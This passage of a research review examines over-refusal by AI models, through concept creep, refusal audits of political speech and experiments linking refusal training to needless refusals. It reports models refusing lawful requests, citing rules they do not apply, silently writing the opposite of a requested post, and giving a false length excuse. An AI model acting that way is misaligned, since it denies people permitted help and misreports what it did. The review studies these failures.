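If a filter treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, it blocks anything more likely than not to be harmful. If it treats a miss as nine times as bad, it blocks anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. This ratio is sensible for nerve agents, where a miss could kill thousands of people. For a category such as "Conceptual Discombobulation", where the worst likely outcome is a few hours of discomfort, the same ratio blocks many requests from philosophy students for very little benefit.

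The evidence that training is this lopsided is indirect. *Data Advisor* counted unsafe replies but not needless refusals, so a developer who chose between versions by its safety scores would have ignored them. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 penalized more severe breaches more heavily, which should reduce the problem as long as someone rates the trivial categories as low in severity.

A pipeline can also correct errors in both directions, so developers can avoid lopsided training. Ming and colleagues found that their guardrail tended to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat, either blocking too much or missing too much. Their system adjusts the training examples to counter whichever error it finds, and the guardrail did worse when they reversed the adjustment.

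### How people's concepts of harm expand

In a 2016 paper, the psychologist Nick Haslam described a similar pattern in his own field. He called the gradual widening of ideas about harm "concept creep" and traced it in abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. In his account, a concept creeps horizontally when it takes in new kinds of cases, as bullying did when the term spread from the schoolyard to the office and the internet. It creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases, such as a single unkind act where the older definition required repeated ones.

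An instruction to name an uncovered category requires horizontal creep. In the toy model, vertical creep follows once no severe cases are left. But Haslam's paper reviews how psychologists have used certain words, so it can show that concepts widened but can't establish why.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested one possible cause, which is that people expand a concept when examples of it become rare. The researchers showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell in steps from 50 percent to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, students in the second group began to call some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue.

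The shift persisted despite several attempts to stop it. It appeared among 39 students who knew how the number of blue dots would change. In a study of 91 students, some were told to stay consistent, and some of those could also win $10 for doing so. The money made the effect smaller but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, the concept of blue shrank.

Two further studies tested judgments closer to harm. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder faces threatening. In the other, participants acted as an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

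Later studies found limits to the effect, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews several of them. Levari reported in 2022 that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare category comes to include more extreme examples, which suggests that people judge each item against the others they have seen. Lyu and colleagues found in 2021 that telling people the correct answer after each judgment can reverse the effect. In judgments of body size, young women showed the effect for thin bodies, while young men showed it for muscular bodies but not for thin ones. The original dot and face studies also had small samples, and FORRT, a site that coordinates replications, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for replication on its page *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

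Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into high and low, first with equal shares of each and then with 90 percent low. Its judgments shifted in the opposite direction from people's. When high numbers were rare, it classified only 61 percent of them correctly, but nearly all of the low ones. A system that simply minimizes its errors does well to favor the common answer. By this logic, a guardrail that encounters less and less harm should become more permissive, unless its developers penalize missed harms especially heavily.

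Their network was far simpler than a language model, and no published study appears to have repeated the dot or ethics-board experiments on a model judge. Such a test would be easy to run. An experimenter could have the judge rate a long series of requests in one conversation, make severe requests rarer over time, and check whether its verdicts on borderline requests changed.

The human effect may matter most for the people who supervise these pipelines. Sangfor's security staff review groups of unfamiliar conversations, and after each update the system stops flagging the category it has just learned. If the system learns the worst categories first, the staff will see milder and milder cases, much as the students on the ethics board did. This is an inference, and some of their working methods may protect them from the effect. They write down each category's boundary, and customers' complaints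 about wrongly blocked questions give them some feedback.

### Finding a victim for every wrong

A check on new categories might require the model to name who would be hurt, but work by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein gives reason to doubt that this would filter out much. Their theory, dyadic morality, holds that people understand wrongdoing as involving someone who acts and someone who suffers. When an act seems wrong but has no victim, people tend to imagine one. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported five studies in which supposedly victimless wrongs led people to perceive victims, think of harm and see more suffering.

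Human writing contains many arguments that disputed conduct harms someone, so a language model trained on it could probably name a victim for nearly anything. For a blasphemous joke between two atheists, it might name believers in general, social cohesion or the jokers' own characters. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that claims of harm became just as easy to make in debates about law. It is an open question whether language models invent victims more readily than people do.

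Other psychologists dispute that harm explains all moral judgment. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge violence and mistreatment much more harshly when the amount or frequency increases, but that such increases make relatively little difference to how they judge sacrilege or deviant sexual acts. If disgust at sacrilege were a perception of harm, more sacrilege should seem clearly worse.

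Researchers also disagree about whether intent matters equally when people judge harm and when they judge other kinds of wrong. Kupfer and colleagues reported no difference. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) closely replicated their study and found a small one. It also found a difference in Kupfer's original data when it analyzed them with a statistical model better suited to rating scales.

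The dispute affects which safeguard would work. If Gray and Schein are right, a model that classifies something as wrong will also classify it as harmful, so a reviewer has to check whether the victim is real. But some objections may have nothing to do with victims, as their critics argue, and in that case requiring the model to name a victim would expose more of them.

### Overlooked harms and human gates

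One reason to expand harm categories is that people have often been slow to recognize real harms. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behavior in intimate and family relationships a specific crime only in 2015. This behavior commonly includes cutting a partner off from friends, which is close to *Data Advisor*'s "Social Isolation" category. Levari and colleagues note that some people regard the expansion of concepts such as abuse and prejudice as a social awakening, but take no position on whether it is good or bad.

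These mechanisms can be limited. Paired benign examples counter the tendency to learn a subject instead of a motive, and a person who can reject proposals adds a check that is otherwise missing. In a rough estimate from the toy model, if a reviewer accepts every real harm and rejects nine out of ten non-harms, 91 percent of the approved categories will be harms at the start. Once 30 of each kind are gone, the figure is still 73 percent, compared with 21 percent for the unreviewed proposals.

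The reviewer also slows the list's growth, because fewer proposals deserve approval over time. But once the model has proposed every harm it can generate, any further approval is a mistake, however careful the reviewer is, so the pipeline needs a rule for when to stop.

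## How often do models refuse lawful requests that are offensive or contrarian?

If drift has already affected the chatbots people use, we would expect them to refuse lawful requests that would harm nobody. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how often this happens with political speech. Most leading models now write most of what users ask for, but a few refuse far more often than the others, and some are much more cautious when the subject is a repressive government.

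The audits count three different things as refusals. If a user asks for a post attacking a court's decision to bar a politician from an election, a chatbot might decline to write it, or agree and then write a post defending the court. If the user also asks whether the chatbot agrees with the court, it might decline to take a side. The user can easily do without the chatbot's opinion, but declining to write the post withholds help with the user's own speech. Writing the opposite post is the hardest to detect, because a search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss it.

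### Declining to write what a user wants to say

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) work for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates for free expression. In August and September 2025, they gave eight models the same 64 prompts. The prompts took sides in live disputes, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in professional women's tournaments and whether COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The researchers left out anything illegal. In 24 prompts, the user wanted the arguments for a position that some people hold. In the other 40, the user wanted a Facebook post promoting a position.

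| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All refused | Same company's model, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
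| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

On average, the eight models refused about 17 percent of the prompts. The six American and French models explained every position, however contrarian. All the refusals to give arguments came from the two Chinese models and concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

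The other six models, then, refused because of the Facebook post, not the idea. A post can mislead or inflame strangers and a private explanation can't, so a developer could describe these refusals as preventing harm. But the harm would depend on the user publishing the post and on other people believing it. A user could also turn the list of arguments into a post in a few minutes.

Refusals fell sharply after the think tank's first test in February 2024, when Anthropic's model refused every request for a Facebook post. The comparison is rough because the researchers later added prompts, but that alone can't easily explain a fall from 100 to 42 percent. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also quote a Meta statement that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7 percent with Llama 3.3 to below 2 percent with Llama 4.

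The test was small. Each model received each prompt once, in English, and the team chose the subjects by consensus. The published results don't break refusals down by theme, so they can't show whether the posts that models refused were the more insulting ones. Replies that contradicted the request counted as refusals, but replies that fulfilled it and added counterarguments did not.

### Flyers and limericks about the powerful

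The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether refusals by models from six companies depend on whom the user wants to criticize. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. Its funding comes from a trust that Meta paid for, but Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026, the researchers sent seven prompts to ten models. Two prompts requested criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three demanded a yes-or-no opinion, and two concerned violence. They ran each prompt five times for each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in each of ten places. Some runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 replies.

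Of the ten places in the study, five actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. That estimate is imprecise because there were only ten places (95 percent confidence interval 2.75 to 27).

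The models differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter regardless of the place. Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the permissive places and 30 percent for the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 16 to 59 percent. (A table about Taiwan in the same report conflicts with some of the figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because its labels are in the wrong rows. The averages are unaffected.)

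Claude Opus 4.1 raised the lower average from about 9 percent for the other nine models to 14 percent for all ten. It refused about 54 percent of the requests about permissive places, including 82.5 percent of those about Taiwan.

Some refusals cited rules that the models didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, and one refusal included the line, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." The same model wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations don't reliably explain why a model behaved as it did.

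Even so, the explanations are a useful guide to the kinds of reasons models have learned to give for refusing. When Claude Opus 4.1 declined to write a flyer against the Chinese government, it cited danger to individuals and the chance that the flyer would be inflammatory. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the king.

Refusing a request because it could endanger the user is paternalistic, and an insult to a king is closer to offense than to harm. A refusal might protect a protester in Bangkok from prison, but it does nothing for one in Brisbane, where the flyer is legal. The researchers sent all their requests from an Australian internet address.

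The models refused more flyers than limericks, which suggests that the prospect of a protest mattered as well as the criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately, using requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity on 18 topics. Some requests only expressed an opinion, while others would help people organize, and each kind came in versions for and against the government. The study set every request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

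Chinese-developed models refused the same request substantially more often when it was set in China. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organize than on whether it criticized the government. The models refused even requests involving peaceful pro-government rallies more often than requests involving only opinions. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress calls to gather. But the models were less selective and also refused some criticism unrelated to organizing.

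Because each model served as its own comparison, its general level of caution can't explain these results. Liu and colleagues also made a simpler comparison between countries, using a separate set of plainly harmful requests. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others, but chance could easily have produced that difference (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when two of the four American models were left out.

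The Oversight Board also requested a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing" violence against an authority, and an argument that such violence is justified. Models refused more than nine in ten of these requests, with little difference between permissive and restrictive places. The limerick is the closest the audit came to tasteless humor, but the results are hard to interpret because the prompt covered both offensive and harmful verse. It allowed a comic verse about a minister getting hit with a pie, which is at worst offensive, but also one urging people to attack him, which could contribute to real harm.

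### Declining to give an opinion

The three opinion prompts produced many more refusals than the flyers and limericks. Models declined in 41 percent of cases to say whether a leader had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest, and the rate was the same for permissive and restrictive places. A reply that gave reasons on both sides without a verdict counted as a refusal, because the prompts required a yes or no answer.

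These refusals are weak evidence of drift, because a company can reasonably want its chatbot to stay out of elections. A librarian might likewise help a patron find attacks on the mayor without criticizing the mayor themselves. The Board's researchers think developers' choices strongly influence how willing a model is to give opinions. Anthropic, for example, publicly aims for even-handedness, and its models declined many of these questions. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost never declined.

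Gemini 3 Flash's results show why auditors should report refusals to give opinions separately. The model wrote every flyer and limerick, and it produced an argument for violence against the authorities 46 percent of the time, yet it was among the models most reluctant to give a political opinion. A single refusal rate for all these prompts would make the model look moderately cautious about everything.

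Some of the opinions that models did give were paternalistic. In 232 replies, models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against an authority in a restrictive place, and 133 of the explanations mentioned risk. For permissive places, 18 of 145 did. The question was whether there were good reasons to protest, and danger to the protester doesn't make a grievance less justified. Warning someone that a protest in Riyadh could lead to arrest is useful and leaves them free to go, but it doesn't answer that question.

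### Writing something other than what the user wanted

Two Princeton researchers, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, looked for replies that comply in form but not in substance. Their study is a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They had language models turn 50 headlines from American news sites into 264 opinion questions. For each question, they requested a direct answer arguing yes, another arguing no, and a social media post on each side.

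GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 refused none of the requests, even when OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the underlying headline as harassment. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each argued "yes" 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Grok and 3 percent for Gemini. When asked for a post arguing "yes", GPT-4o reversed the position 11 percent of the time and DeepSeek did so 13 percent of the time.

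Many of the reversed posts had nothing to do with offense. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each reversed three of five posts opposing public funding, including for public broadcasting. On whether event organizers should always put safety first, Grok wrote that organizers were ruining the fun, while DeepSeek warned that those who neglected safety were playing with fire. The models seem to have drifted toward whichever side sounded more responsible, though this is an inference from a few examples.

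Other requests were for insulting posts, including one suggesting that people should feel ashamed of being bisexual. All four models reversed some of the posts on LGBT subjects. The study counts such reversals as restrictions on expression. Whether they are mistakes depends on whether the post would cause harm or only offense, and counting them doesn't answer that question. But if the models had openly refused, users would at least have known what had happened.

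Some of the reversals may be classification errors. GPT-4o classified the position each text took, and it agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. But it classified only 3 percent of GPT-4o's direct answers meant to argue "no" as having switched sides, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the 22 percent rate for posts. The instructions may also have confused the models, which had to argue against a proposition in a post that didn't mention the original question.

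Models can also give users less than they wanted by hedging. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat opposing political sides alike and measured how often they refuse political requests. GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 3 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 percent and Grok 4.3 10 percent. The same models added unrequested counterarguments or caveats in 27 to 42 percent of replies. Phan and colleagues treat this as a matter of style, since a reply can include a caveat and still do what the user asked.

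Their own benchmark uses blunter requests, such as asking for a paragraph on how bad something is, and pairs subjects that Americans associate with the left and the right. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity, but its reply about Islam began, "I can't help with a blanket attack on Islam or any religion," and then offered criticism of particular laws, movements and interpretations. A believer could find either text offensive, so a consistent rule against offending people would have treated both requests alike.

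GPT-5.5 rated each reply on this benchmark as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. It scored 76 percent itself and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64 percent, both far lower than their refusal rates would suggest. GPT-5.5 was rating its own replies, but Phan and colleagues found that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

They also added the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its Claude app. Claude's helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 percent, while its score for treating the two sides alike rose from 39 to 51 percent. The audits described here mostly tested models through APIs, without such instructions, so they may understate the hedging that ordinary users encounter.

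This kind of caution isn't hard to remove. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 political prompts and rewarded replies that were both helpful and balanced. Its refusal rate fell from 4 percent to zero, its helpfulness score rose from 52 to 95 percent, and it treated the two sides more consistently.

### Repeating an encyclopedia

Researchers can avoid questions of taste almost entirely by requesting text that is already public and neutral in tone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* asked models to repeat the contents of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, running the test every two weeks in the summer of 2025.

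GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages, DeepSeek about 2.5 percent and GPT-4.1 3.9 percent. In about 70 percent of its refusals, GPT-4.1 gave the page's length as the reason. That explanation is doubtful because, after the model refused one page as too long, the researchers found more than 380 instances over several rounds of testing in which it had repeated a longer one. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4 percent of pages, mostly for violence. The flagged pages included a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

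Average refusal rates were low, but refusals were concentrated on certain subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of pages on subjects sensitive in China. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 percent in early September 2025, but that was only two pages. GPT-4.1 also began refusing more pages about abortion, and the researchers repeated some of those requests 100 times to check whether the increase was random. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers.

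OpenAI had announced no change in its policy on abortion. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but the researchers say only that the two may be connected. This matters for detecting drift because a single audit could test a model just before or just after a sudden change like this one. Measuring a gradual trend would take many rounds of testing with the same prompts.

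The refusal figures also leave out silent failures, in which a model replies without doing what it was asked. The researchers analyzed these separately. When told to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced text calling the island an inalienable part of China. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version without the disturbing parts.

### Helping people break bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested one kind of contrarian request, in which a user wants help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. Examples include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively. A language model wrote 1,290 cases, covering rules made by governments, landlords, schools, churches and others. About 200 were control cases in which the rule was fair. A separate automated check kept a case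 only if a reasonable person would quickly agree with its description of the rule.

Across 18 model versions from seven families, only 24.6 percent of replies about bad rules gave advice that the user could act on. The other 75.4 percent either refused outright or offered something else, such as sympathy or a suggestion to consult a lawyer. Counting both as refusals makes the figure look worse than it would in most audits. For example, a chatbot that suggests a tenant file a formal complaint has given some help, and that may be better advice than how to dodge the rule.

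A model judge classified 57 percent of the cases as requiring knowledge that others could use to do harm, such as how to get past a security system. In the remaining cases, models still didn't help 59.6 percent of the time. Pattison and colleagues admit that the judge may have been too sensitive, which would mean the remaining cases were mostly low-stakes.

In 57.5 percent of the cases with bad rules, the model's reply discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, though human reviewers found that the judge identified such discussion too readily. More than half of the replies that didn't help included it. This suggests that the models could tell good rules from bad ones to some extent but seldom acted on the difference.

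Grok 4 helped most often, giving usable advice in 58 percent of the cases with bad rules. But it also helped in 33.5 percent of the cases where the rule was fair, compared with an average of about 4 percent for all the models. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that a model distinguishes well between bad rules and fair ones.

These refusals don't fit neatly into Feinberg's four grounds. Some protect third parties, and others protect the user from punishment. When a refusal does neither, the only remaining reason for it is that someone in authority made a rule, and the existence of a rule doesn't by itself show that anyone is harmed. Unlike the other audits, this one includes acts that may be illegal, so its results are weak evidence of how models treat lawful speech.

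### How much refusal of the merely offensive remains

Leading models probably refuse about one in ten requests for contrarian political writing that doesn't involve a repressive government. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested six American and French models, which refused 11 percent on average, and the Oversight Board found 14 percent. Phan and colleagues tested five models from spring 2026, whose refusal rates ranged from 1 to 10 percent. The prompts differed too much for these figures to show a trend. The choice of model matters more than the average, since some models refused almost nothing and one refused more than half.

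There is much less evidence on material that is only offensive. Most of the audit prompts were about politics and used sober language. None of the audits systematically tested crude jokes, blasphemy or insults between friends, although these are the clearest cases of offense without harm. Benchmarks of harmless prompts that sound alarming can't show whether a model refuses offensive requests it has understood, because they only test whether it misreads harmless ones. The figures may also be out of date, since the newest models in the audits are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

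None of these studies shows that automatically added harm categories caused any of the refusals. The auditors could see only the replies, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that no company they examined discloses its training datasets. The Oversight Board lists biases in the training data, the combined effects of later training, and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but says it can't tell them apart. For example, a model could have learned caution about the Thai king from training text about people imprisoned for insulting him.

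The fall in refusals after February 2024 is some evidence against the idea that drift outweighs every other influence on refusals. If companies had steadily added offensive and contrarian speech to their lists of harms, and nothing had counteracted this, refusals of such speech should have risen. But a company might add doubtful categories while also training its models to refuse less, and the audits would show only the net effect. Separating the two effects would require training otherwise identical models with and without the added categories.

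## Does training on more harm categories cause over-refusal?

Researchers who train their own models can change one part of the training data and measure how refusals change, which auditors of commercial chatbots can't do. Their experiments leave little doubt that refusal training causes over-refusal, and they show that a model can over-refuse badly after training on a single harm category. It is harder to tell whether training on more harm categories makes over-refusal worse.

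### Measuring over-refusal

Most of these experiments use one of two benchmarks. XSTest has the 250 handwritten prompts mentioned earlier, which sound alarming but are safe, along with unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but aren't, in ten categories including violence, sex and illegal activity. An automated pipeline produced them by rewriting other prompts. On both benchmarks, the over-refusal score is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses.

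*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights. On OR-Bench, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 0.26 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 40.70 percent for Airavata, an Indian model. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.22 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44 percent. Most of the models date from early 2025 or before, and none is a leading commercial model, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

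Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing benign prompts was almost unrelated to the rate of giving unsafe replies to harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata gave unsafe replies to 11.70 percent of harmful prompts despite refusing many benign prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both needless refusals (0.80 percent) and unsafe replies (0.16 percent). By contrast, OR-Bench had earlier found that, among 32 models, the safer ones refused more benign prompts. Neither comparison can show whether training on more harm categories causes over-refusal, because the models differ in too many other ways.

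### Who decided that a prompt was benign?

Almost nobody would object to answering XSTest's safe prompts, so a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model would write a blasphemous limerick. Some OR-Bench prompts are closer to requests that people disagree about answering. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to help build a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. Hasan and Biswas note that many of the needless refusals they found involved persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects.

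Benchmarks can also class contrarian requests as harmful. In one XSTest prompt that Hasan and Biswas treat as adversarial, the user asks for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. They label Llama-3-8B's refusal as safe and a DeepSeek model's list of reasons as unsafe. An auditor of political speech might score the replies the other way around, since the user wanted arguments for a position that some people hold.

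The same study used two model judges from different companies. They produced nearly the same refusal rates for benign prompts, but substantially different rates of unsafe replies to harmful prompts. This is unsurprising, because refusals are easy to recognize, while judging a reply unsafe requires a view about what counts as harm.

Researchers who build training data face the same problem, and many let a model decide. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) accepted a request as benign only if GPT-4o answered it. If GPT-4o refuses too many requests on a subject, this check will remove the examples that could have taught another model to refuse fewer. López-Ávila and colleagues used a safety classifier to check much of their data, but acknowledge that where to draw the line around harmful persuasion is "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth".

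### Changing the amount of safety data

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) showed that models responded safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts when only about 5 percent of their training examples paired a toxic prompt with a safe refusal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes repeating this recipe on three newer models, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models resisted more than 90 percent of toxic prompts, and the smallest about 75 percent. But refusals of harmless prompts that sounded toxic exceeded 20 percent. The two refusal rates rose together as training continued, which is good evidence that the refusal training caused both increases.

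In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied the share of safety examples from zero to 60 percent while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, improved sharply at first but only modestly beyond 5 percent. A pipeline that keeps generating refusal examples may therefore add little protection against familiar attacks, although it could still cover dangers that the jailbreak tests leave out.

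### One category is enough

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals that all concerned political persuasion. After this training, the model refused 185 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (74 percent), up from 5 (2 percent). The training also cut unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks from an average of 26.26 percent to 0.14 percent. But a model that refuses nearly everything would also score well on those benchmarks, and the researchers say they can't separate the safety gain from the rise in needless refusals.

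This result counts against the simple causal claim that each new category adds its own share of needless refusals. The training data covered one narrow topic, yet the model began refusing questions unrelated to politics. The data contained no examples of requests that the model should answer. In other runs, the researchers mixed about 5,000 ordinary requests and their answers with some 32,000 refusals, and the model refused 15.2 percent of the XSTest prompts. When the model itself had written the answers and a classifier had checked them, it refused only 5.2 percent.

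### The choice of benign examples

Adding benign examples doesn't always reduce over-refusal, because they may be too unlike the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse. They trained it on a public set of harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with one of two sets of benign requests. One set had about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The other had only 248, each made by removing the harmful part of a request in the training data.

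| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

With the general examples, the model refused almevery mathematics problem, though no sensible harm category would cover them. The matched examples nearly eliminated those refusals and made the model somewhat less safe, but it still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts, far more than before training. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures are approximate, but the difference between the two sets is much too large for counting errors to explain.

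The wording of refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes models trained on the same 256 harmful queries with different replies. Models trained on replies that gave only a reason refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on replies that opened with a standard refusal statement. In another test, the researchers added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 replies to queries containing a particular word, such as "drug", "steal" or "shoot". Both the repeated wording and its link to particular words affected false refusals. The harmful queries were the same throughout, so the list of categories can't explain the difference.

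### What the model learns from a refusal

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for harmless wording that a model learns to associate with refusing. One of their harmful examples is a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents, and its harmless counterpart is a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. After training on harmful examples alone, the model refused every harmless counterpart, up from 3.63 percent before. When the researchers made these requests much vaguer, such as how to obtain documents safely from an office, the model still refused 96.39 percent of them.

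Words for groups of people can trigger refusals too. Hasan and Biswas quote a person who wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B refused to respond because its reply might seem discriminatory. Even hate speech, one of the best-justified harm categories, can produce refusals that insult the people it is meant to protect.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a mathematical account of how refusals spread. If a model learns to refuse prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

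ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how strongly a training step on prompt x changes the model's response to another prompt, x′. In the study, K was high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic, and it stayed high throughout training. Teaching the model to refuse toxic prompts therefore also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

This account suggests that the kind of category could matter, because refusals would spread most easily within a subject. They would therefore do the most damage in subjects where most people asking are innocent, such as moral dilemmas. But this is an inference from the equation, and none of these studies measured K for an automatically generated category.

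### Shared and separate signals of harm

Adding a category could affect refusals in general or only refusals near its own subject. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for both kinds of signal inside three models, using the 11 categories of CatQA. For each category c, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity, v_c. They did the same for a mixture of all the categories to get a general harm signal. They then removed the general part from each category's signal:

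r_c = v_c − (v_c · g)g

Here g is the general signal scaled to length one, and r_c is what remains of the category's own signal. The researchers added r_c to the model's activity while it processed a harmless instruction, then checked whether the model now classified the instruction as harmful.

In all three models, the category for hate, harassment and violence and the category for adult content had the largest effects. CatQA's adult content category includes adult-themed humor, which people usually object to because it is offensive. Political campaigning and tailored financial advice had little or no effect of this kind. A model therefore doesn't necessarily have a strong separate signal for every subject on a list of harms, though the shared signal could still lead it to refuse.

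A signal that made a model judge more things harmful didn't necessarily make it refuse more often. In Qwen2.5, the hate signal raised the rate of harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals 1.0 percent of the time. The signal for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1 percent of the time. The experiment altered the activity of finished models, so it can't show what would happen if training added a twelfth category.

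Guardrails can also generalize to categories missing from their training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small filter on the WildGuardMix dataset, then trained another version without any examples from four of its topics. The second filter did about as well on three of those topics. Its F1 score was unchanged for disinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. It did much worse on copyright violations, where the score fell from 87.3 to 62.2.

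One explanation is that the filter learned a general idea of unsafe requests that covers violence and fraud but not copyright. If so, adding an unusual category may change what the filter blocks much more than adding one that resembles existing categories. Deleting a doubtful category from a list also wouldn't necessarily stop a filter from blocking requests in that category.

This experiment comes closest to testing the number of categories, but it measured how well the filter caught harmful prompts, not whether the shorter list led to fewer false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu measured false alarms on XSTest, but only across different training datasets. One version of their filter wrongly blocked 5.6 percent of safe prompts after training on WildGuardMix and 40 percent after training on Aegis2.0. Aegis2.0 has an open-ended "Other" category, but WildGuardMix also has more than a dozen categories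 and the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding categories.

### Remedies and what they cost

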